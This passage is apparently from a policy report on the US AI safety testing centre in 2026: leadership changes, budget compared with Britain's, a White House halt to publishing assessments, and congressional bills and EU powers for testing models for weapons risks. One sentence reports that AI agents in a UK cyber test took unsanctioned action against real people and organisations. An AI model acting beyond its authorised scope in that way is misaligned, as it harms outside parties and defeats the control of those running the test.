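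Chris Fall took over about a week after the Post's report. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and later worked for MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). His contacts at the Energy Department might have helped the centre with nuclear weapons, the subject where it depends most on others.

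Fall held the post for about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. A department official said that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. In a letter to the commerce secretary that August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the White House had ousted both men, although he wrote elsewhere in the letter that Fall resigned. Neither the department nor Fall appears to have given a fuller explanation.

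NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became the centre's acting head while continuing to run the agency. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but nearly 16 weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the post was still empty. If Fall was a stopgap, the centre had a permanent director for four days in that time.

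The autumn name change to CAISSI probably mattered least. The September order on the term "super intelligence" did not require agencies to change existing contracts, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, so the companies' testing agreements presumably stayed as they were.

Engineers can run their existing tests without a permanent director, but a vacancy does more harm to projects that take a year or need another agency's help. Active Site's laboratory trial occupied four people for over a year, and a director who expects to leave within weeks has little reason to start a similar one. A director arranging a classified nuclear test would have to persuade the Energy Department to lend weapons scientists and a company to supply its model. Both would want to know that the director would stay long enough to keep any promises. No published account shows that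 the centre dropped such a project in 2026, so this harm is inferred from how the work is done.

### Comparing the budget with Britain's

Congress gives the US centre $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, while Transformer wrote in July that the UK institute had almost six times the US centre's funding. The estimates differ mostly because Transformer includes a $10 million loan to the US centre from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for government computing projects. The loan covers two years, so it adds $5 million to the total for 2026.

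| | US centre | British multiple | Implied British budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Associated Press, appropriation only | $10 million | about 8 | about $80 million |
| Transformer, with half the loan | about $15 million | almost 6 | almost $90 million |

The implied British budgets differ by roughly a tenth, which rounding or exchange rates could explain. The eightfold ratio is the better guide to the centre's long-term resources, because the loan runs out after two years. If the centre has to repay the loan from later appropriations, it will also have less to spend in those years.

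Both ratios compare only two offices, and each country's total effort is larger. Other US agencies pay the specialists they lend to the centre through the TRAINS taskforce, and NNSA has its own budget for nuclear work. The British figure presumably includes money that the institute pays to outside organisations, such as RAND for its trial on cyber-attacks. The US government as a whole may therefore be closer to Britain's than the centre is to the institute.

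Staff numbers are harder to establish. Transformer puts the ratio of British to US staff at more than three to one but gives no headcount for either office. The closest dated British figures are more than 30 researchers in May 2024 and more than 60 contributors to the December 2025 trends report, and neither is a count of all employees. The US centre does not appear to have published a comparable number.

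If the UK institute has almost six times the US centre's money and over three times its staff, it has up to twice as much to spend per employee. The difference could pay for computing power, outside specialists or laboratory work. Five laboratory trials of Active Site's size would use up nearly all of the US centre's $10 million annual appropriation. A trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success from 5% to 10% could cost more than that appropriation. The UK institute could pay for such a trial and still have most of its budget left.

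### The halt to publication

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. They wanted the halt to last while the government implemented the executive order on AI that Trump had signed on 2 June. The article gave no end date.

The order asks the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop the classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to Budd (2026), a Republican senator who wrote to the White House about the halt. Pausing publication of cyber results makes some sense, since a civilian office might otherwise publish figures that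 another part of the government was trying to keep secret. This is a poor reason to withhold biology results, because the classified process does not cover biology.

People familiar with the matter also described a struggle over who should test AI models. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control, and some complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre already did. A national security memo published that month mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not the centre. White House officials also told the centre to take down its May announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI while the order was being completed. OpenAI sided with the centre and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. This support only partly reflects the centre's skill, since a company might prefer a familiar tester to an intelligence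 agency.

But the centre soon published again. On 17 July NIST (2026) published the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the halt became public. That month CAISI (2026) and the UK institute also published a joint preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Kimi K3 assessment evidently came out before the planned release of the model's weights on 27 July, so it could warn people before copies spread.

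Both reports were mainly about Chinese models, so officials may have meant the halt to cover only American ones, or they may have approved exceptions one by one. An exemption for Chinese models would fit Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the centre to study such models for propaganda and censorship and to publish its findings "as appropriate". But the pattern is weak evidence of what officials intended, because the centre had apparently published no report devoted to an American model since its December 2024 report on o1, so a ban on such reports would have visibly changed little. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" fits the period after July better than the weeks just after the order.

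The centre's published assessments also became narrower. Khanna cited reporting that its latest assessments of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda. Its report on Kimi K3 covered only hacking, while its report on GLM-5.2 had included sensitive biology questions. Outsiders cannot tell whether the centre asked Kimi K3 such questions and kept the answers private, or never asked them.

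The UK institute, AISI, kept publishing. It released its own results on the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its willingness to report this accident gives readers some reason to believe its other findings. But it did not publish detailed biology results for the newest models, so the American halt was not the only reason for the lack of public information on that subject.

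Members of both parties asked questions about the administration's conduct. Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, but Senator Ted Budd had written to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", and argued that its findings helped other researchers and alerted businesses to security flaws in Chinese models. His office made the request public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

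On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decided who could use advanced models (Washington Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, 2026). They addressed their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) to six people: the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios and Cairncross. Ten days later Khanna wrote only to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He asked for the "specific justifications" for the changes of director, the missing documents and the blocked reports, and set a deadline of 1 September. The choice of addressees shows that even members of Congress found it hard to know who was in charge. When the Associated Press asked about the centre in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions.

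### Who decided on Mythos and Fable

Three days after the Journal reported the halt, the Commerce Department used its powers under a 2018 export control law to require a licence for Anthropic's two newest models. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives letter to Lutnick, dates the action to 12 June. Anthropic switched the models off, and the department relented within three weeks.

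Transformer concluded that the US centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, even though the centre should have been well placed to inform it. The centre's own department made the decision, which depended partly on what the models could do. Transformer reported that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall was briefed on the model's technical abilities, but described the centre as only "peripherally involved".

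According to a Politico report that Transformer summarised, seven officials took part in the early discussions. They were Cairncross, Lutnick, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the Commerce Department's export control chief Jeffrey Kessler, and three members of the White House staff. Nobody from the centre was on the list. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while an economic adviser argued for terms easier on industry.

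No settled procedure existed for bringing a test result into these discussions. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a team "taking shape on the fly" that June. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had led AI policy, was stepping back, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave. Influence was passing to a wider group of officials and aides.

The centre tested the model and the department acted within days, so Lutnick or Kessler may have read the results and been influenced by them. But neither the department nor the centre published the results, and the public accounts attribute the reversal to pressure from senior officials without mentioning any new test. Transformer also found that the centre played only a marginal part in the administration's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On the available evidence, Transformer's conclusion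 about the centre's influence is probably right.

The main concern about Mythos was hacking, which had the attention of a cabinet secretary and a White House office. A warning about biology would have reached fewer influential officials that summer, because the White House had few biosecurity specialists. The loss of policy staff and the centre's lack of authority therefore make each other worse.

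The chance that a test changes a decision depends on all three steps between the laboratory and the official:

P(decision changes) = P(testers find the danger) × P(officials hear of it) × P(officials act on it),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose that the three values are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a 20% chance. If staff cuts reduce the first value to 0.6, the chance falls to 15%. If every tester stays but officials are only half as likely to hear of the result, it falls to 10%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a centre that keeps its experts can lose more of its usefulness than one that loses a quarter of its ability to find danger.

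The UK institute has no power to block a release either, but its staff are closer to the people who decide. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He too had a temporary title, but a head who already knows the security services can get a worrying result to them quickly.

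### Reporting to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that three senior officials from the US centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the move was needed. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns was removed.

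In an Associated Press article in November, two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This looser arrangement may be the October plan in practice, or a substitute for it. Neither account names the officials involved, so it is unclear whether they include anyone responsible for biological or chemical weapons.

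Supporters of the closer link expect it to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos decision is good reason to expect more prominence, because an official close to the decision-makers is more likely to be consulted. More money is less certain, because the centre's basic budget comes from Congress.

Critics fear that the White House might alter or withhold the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, also objected to treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and said such consequential decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The halt to publication gives some support to the fear of White House interference, since Cairncross helped impose the halt and was then supposed to supervise the centre's officials. There is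 no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding.

Political pressure could make the centre too harsh as well as too lenient, a danger that these critics did not stress. The White House removed Burns at least partly because of its quarrel with one company. An official might too readily believe a report that an Anthropic model gives dangerous help with biology, and be too slow to believe the same report about a company in favour. The centre's scientists therefore need to be able to record their findings before anyone with a stake in the result sees them. The centre chose its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance. Doing the same for American models would make later changes easier to notice, provided that someone outside the White House could see the original plan.

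In Britain, Leung works for both the institute and the prime minister, and the institute still publishes. This suggests that an evaluator can be close to a head of government and keep publishing. The American arrangement has fewer safeguards because it is informal, and no public document specifies who may delay a report, whether the centre's scientists can object, or which official must answer to Congress.

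It also depended on people who soon left. Trump fired Cairncross in November because he lacked the credentials for the job, according to an unnamed person quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. By then, Stephen Miller had replaced Wiles as chief of staff. Trump nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as Cairncross's permanent successor. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is acting cyber director until the Senate confirms her, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump names Jay Clayton acting national cyber director*.

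Clayton already led the Super Intelligence Force, a group that Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None comes from the Commerce Department or NIST.

It is unclear whether Clayton has also taken over Cairncross's role in supervising the centre. If he has, the 18 intelligence agencies he oversees could help the scientists' work on nuclear and biological weapons by supplying knowledge of real attackers that a standards agency lacks. But intelligence agencies publish little, and analysts told the Journal in June that the centre would probably stop sharing its findings with outside researchers if security agencies gained more control.

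## Other arrangements: European powers, US bills and private auditors

The US centre relies on companies for access to their models, on other agencies for weapons specialists, and on senior officials to act on its findings, but it cannot compel any of them. The European Union can fine a company that refuses to let it test a model. In Congress, one bill would give the US centre a legal basis and more money, while others would assign much of the checking to private auditors or to a security agency. All of these arrangements draw on the same small group of people who understand both weapons and language models.

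### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on *general-purpose AI models*, which include the models behind chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies must assess and reduce the risks of such models themselves, and the Commission's AI Office checks their work.

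If a company's documents do not provide enough information, the office can evaluate the model. It can demand to use the model through the company's interface or to see the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to run the tests. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the office to a danger. If an evaluation raises a serious concern, the Commission can tell the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

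A company that refuses access or ignores such a demand can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. The UK institute had no comparable remedy when it reportedly lost access to new American models for 17 days in September 2026.

The Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission's AI Office has a much weaker claim to unreleased models. This matters for weapons risks because the British and American bodies do some of their most useful work before release, when a company can still fix a fault before anyone exploits it. A company could also release a model outside Europe first.

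### How the AI Office buys expertise

When the European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, including technologists, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. It does not appear to have published how many of them know any biology, chemistry or nuclear science, and it has turned to contractors for those subjects.

In July 2025 the EU AI Office invited bids for €9 million of technical help, divided into six contracts, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was worth about €1.8 million. In February 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced that this contract had gone to a group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety and red-teams models.

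Over three years, the group will hold workshops with the AI Office to agree on threat scenarios and danger thresholds, build tests, red-team models and brief the Commission on new developments. SecureBio provides the biology expertise and SaferAI the risk modelling. Three subcontractors cover threat scenarios, evaluation software and weapons expertise. According to the tender notice reproduced in AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Commission wanted some of the new tests to be private to it. This should make it harder for companies to train their models on the questions.

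SecureBio (2026) plans to adapt its existing virology test, write new tests for threats that current ones miss, and measure how human experts do on the same tasks. The expert scores would fill a gap in work such as DualChem, the American chemistry test, since Scale AI's published results for it apparently included no human scores.

The budget of €600,000 a year is small for work on four kinds of weapon. It would pay for four full-time specialists at an assumed €150,000 each. The whole contract is worth about as much as Active Site's single laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million. The money is enough for the group to write good questions and red-team models, but not to run a large trial with novices as well.

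By the start of December 2026, ten months after the announcement, neither the contractors nor the Commission appeared to have published a biological or nuclear assessment of any model. They may have done useful work in private, so progress is hard to judge from outside. The Commission's power to evaluate models began six months after the announcement, and the office may have to use it before its new tests are ready.

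SecureBio also has a contract with the US centre. Sharing a contractor saves both governments from paying twice for the same tests, but it makes their opinions less independent. Suppose that each government has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their tests are independent, the chance that both miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or 4%. If both use the same questions written by the same biologists, it could be close to 20%.

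The AI Office is least equipped to assess nuclear weapons misuse. France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, has no obligation to share its designs with the Commission. FAR.AI names a subcontractor, Nemesys Insights, for weapons expertise but does not say whether anyone there has access to nuclear secrets. The Commission employs scientists who help to inspect civil nuclear plants and analyse smuggled uranium and plutonium. They could test whether a chatbot helps someone obtain nuclear material, which is the hardest part of building a bomb, even if they could not judge a weapon design. The AI Office has not announced any such test.

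### A legal basis for the US centre

No law establishes the US centre or defines its duties, so a commerce secretary could reshape or close it. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would require the Commerce Department to keep such a centre within NIST. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The House science committee approved it a week later.

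The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version before the committee, would direct the centre's director to offer companies voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests, on subjects including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. NIST's current list of examples for the centre omits nuclear weapons, so including them would extend its stated work. The director would have to consult the energy and defence secretaries and the intelligence agencies, who have most of the relevant knowledge.

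Companies could still refuse to take part. The bill gives the director no regulatory power and prevents governments from regulating a company on the basis of information it hands over. The centre could not publish that information without the company's consent. These protections would help keep companies cooperating, but they might also leave the public with very little information. The director could publish evaluations but would have no duty to do so.

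The bill also addresses the centre's lack of influence. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send findings directly to the National Security Council. In June 2026 the centre was only marginally involved in the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. A right to attend would have cost nothing and might have mattered more than a larger budget, although officials could still have settled the question informally beforehand.

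The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's present appropriation, but Congress would still have to vote the money each year. The real increase would be smaller because the centre also has a temporary loan. The centre would expire five years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed it.

Obernolte considers $20 million too little. He proposed $100 million in committee but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's sources said a House rule limited the bill to $20 million. At a July hearing, Obernolte told the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, that the centre would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reported.

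That would put the centre slightly above press estimates of the UK institute's budget. A laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success could use more than half of a $20 million budget but only about a ninth of a $100 million one.

Kratsios agreed that the centre needed more resources, and said it should also be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or periods in government between private-sector jobs. These tours suit AI engineers, whose knowledge of the latest systems goes out of date quickly, but they work less well for classified work. If a clearance took nine months, someone on a two-year tour would have only 15 months to use it.

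Kratsios's plan also depends on people the White House may not trust. It removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the centre's director after four days, and he is the kind of person who might accept a tour of duty. An engineer who saw his removal might prefer to stay in a private job. Another reasonable worry is that a tester who expects to return to an AI company has a reason not to upset it.

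H.R. 9363 would let the centre hire up to 15 experts at special pay rates no higher than the vice president's salary. Those 15 would have to cover hacking and AI engineering as well as three or four kinds of weapon. Obernolte also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove this cap.

The committee's 29–0 vote was the latest action on the bill listed in Modern Action's August summary. The full House does not appear to have voted on it by the start of December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

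### Which department should host the work

H.R. 9363 would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into a separate agency within the department. Two people familiar with the committee's discussions told Transformer that some members had considered more drastic moves, to the departments of Energy, War (the Pentagon) or State.

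One argument for the Energy Department is its staff's expertise. NNSA's specialists have red-teamed Claude in a top-secret system. The department's laboratories also employ biologists, and Los Alamos has run its own trial with novices. A tester there could show a puzzling answer to a cleared weapons designer the same afternoon, without asking another agency for help. Supporters of a move also point out that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could make it reluctant to warn about a successful American product.

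But the Energy Department has its own conflicts of interest. It has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and one of its laboratories is a large Claude customer. Moving the team there would not necessarily keep it together either, since NNSA lost engineers and physicists to the 2025 buyouts.

The American AI Security Act would instead give the central role to the National Security Agency. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Companies would have to let the agency review powerful models before release, under rules written by the Commerce Department. The reviews would cover hacking and assistance with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and companies would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before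 releasing a model.

The agency would have 30 days for a review, or 60 with an extension. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model. An agency with too few biologists might therefore not finish testing a dangerous model before the company could release it. The National Security Agency is expert in codes and hacking, so it would probably have to borrow biologists from elsewhere. Sixty days is also too short for a laboratory trial with novices, so the reviewers would have to rely on question sets and red-teaming.

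Supporters of a civilian host think it is more likely to win the trust of scientists and companies. CSIS wants Congress to fund NIST and the centre in proportion to their duties, with specialists from other agencies helping through the TRAINS taskforce. It also wants the centre to lead tests of biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. Researchers at a university or non-profit may be more willing to share such a tool with a standards office than with an agency that builds warheads or collects intelligence. A civilian office can also publish more of its methods, so outsiders can find mistakes.

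The US centre's record supports part of this argument. Five companies have signed testing agreements with it, and OpenAI sided with it when White House officials halted its publications. But the halt showed that civilian status does not guarantee openness.

Moving the whole centre to a security agency looks unnecessary, because most biology tests do not need secret information and NNSA tested Claude without taking over the rest of the government's work on AI. It would make more sense to let the civilian centre run the biology tests and arrange access to models, and to pay NNSA to run the nuclear tests.

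The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a similar arrangement in a June 2026 draft bill, under which the Energy Department and NIST would jointly run a programme for testing AI systems. National laboratories would normally charge for their help, so a centre with $20 million could afford only limited time from their weapons scientists.

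### Licensed private auditors

The main proposal in the Great American AI Act was to make developers of the most advanced models hire a private auditor if their revenue exceeded $500 million. The US centre would license these auditors, each called an "independent verification organization". Obernolte and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page draft on 4 June, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

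The auditors would check whether a company obeyed the law and whether its precautions against catastrophic risks were good enough. These checks would take place twice a year and whenever the centre's director asked, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Companies would have to give the auditors prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The auditors would report to the director, but companies would not have to follow their recommendations.

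Private firms can pay higher salaries than the government can, and the AI companies would pay much of the cost. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, partly to run the licensing scheme.

The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes a similar market for biological risks alone. The government would define the safety outcomes, and licensed auditors would enforce them using technical standards from NIST or the US centre. For example, the government might require that a model give useful answers to no more than 1% of the dangerous questions in a secret test set. Auditors could compete to check this more cheaply or better.

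Under either plan, the government would still need scientists to decide which questions are dangerous, what counts as useful, and whether an auditor's virology test is any good. A licensing official without their expertise could check little more than the auditor's paperwork.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, kept the auditors but left out the centre. A new under secretary of commerce would run the scheme. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this post in a single line. The bill authorises no money or special hiring for the office, yet gives the under secretary 180 days to write several sets of rules. The essay also says that Paul Christiano, the US centre's head of AI safety, had recently left, which would mean a new office could not count on his experience.

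As written, the new bill would give the government more power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), auditors would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order and for a renewable 90 days under a final one. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need continuous assessment by a licensed auditor.

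The definition of catastrophic risk could be hard to apply to weapons. It covers help "not otherwise publicly available" and excludes publicly accessible information, so it resembles the idea of uplift in focusing on what the model adds. But a chatbot might do most harm by repeatedly helping a beginner to apply published methods and correct mistakes. A company could argue that its model had only repeated public information. An auditor could reply that no publication explains why this particular person's experiment failed, but may not want to press the point because the company pays for the audit.

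The bill offers some protection against this pressure. In its separate yearly audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans, neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial stake in the other, and payment could not depend on the result (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The auditor would need experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models. The rules for these audits do not mention biology or weapons.

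The plan's future is uncertain. Obernolte hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets in January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that her latest outline would let states keep stricter laws. Lieu's bill would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down AI systems. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let only the commerce secretary restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress would have to choose between the two departments.

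### Whether auditors need secrets

Private organisations such as Active Site and SecureBio already do much of the evaluation work in biology without classified knowledge. Private auditors would mainly lack intelligence about attackers, but officials could give them realistic scenarios without revealing where the information came from.

Gottheimer's objection that outside testers lack clearances is much stronger for nuclear weapons, where auditors would face the same problem as Anthropic's staff. The private contractors that run Los Alamos and Livermore have cleared employees, and the Energy Department could clear some of an auditor's employees too. But those employees could not explain an alarming answer to the AI company paying them.

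The FRONTIER Act would let auditors hire specialists for part of an assessment while remaining fully responsible for all of it. In a nuclear assessment, the lead auditor might have to sign a conclusion without being allowed to see the reasons for it. With a list like the one NNSA gave Anthropic, she could still check whether the company's classifier caught every kind of conversation on the list, but NNSA would have to judge whether the list was complete.

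### The three designs compared

The table compares the designs on the five kinds of expertise that a weapons evaluation needs, and on access and power.

| | EU AI Office | US centre under H.R. 9363 | Auditors under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of real attackers | What member states choose to share | Consultation with intelligence agencies | What the government chooses to share |
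| Weapons-relevant science | Contractors, stronger in biology than on nuclear design | Other agencies and some specially paid experts | Good in biology; cleared subcontractors for nuclear weapons |
| AI engineering | Staff and contractors | Staff on tours of duty | Probably strong, at private salaries |
| Experimental design and statistics | Contractors, with little money for trials | NIST's measurement experts, with money for a few trials | Depends on the licensing rules |
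| Handling classified material | No known access to nuclear secrets | Classified tests, with help from the Energy Department | Only firms with clearances |
| Access to models | Compulsory once a model is on the European market | Voluntary | Compulsory for the largest companies |
| Power to act | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal | None, but a place in policy discussions | Referral to the commerce secretary, who can suspend a model |

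The EU has the strongest powers already in force but little access to nuclear secrets. H.R. 9363 would bring the US centre closer to those secrets but give it no power over companies. Combining the US bills could work better. The centre would set the tests, auditors would run most of them, and NNSA would handle the nuclear part. This would still require about $100 million, because the centre would have to supervise the auditors as well as test models itself.

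More money and legal power would not quickly produce more specialists. Licensed auditors would recruit from the same pool as governments and AI companies, and could outbid the governments. One of the US centre's senior policy advisers has already left for Scale AI. If auditing became compulsory before anyone had trained more specialists, the new firms might hire the scientists the centre needed to supervise them.
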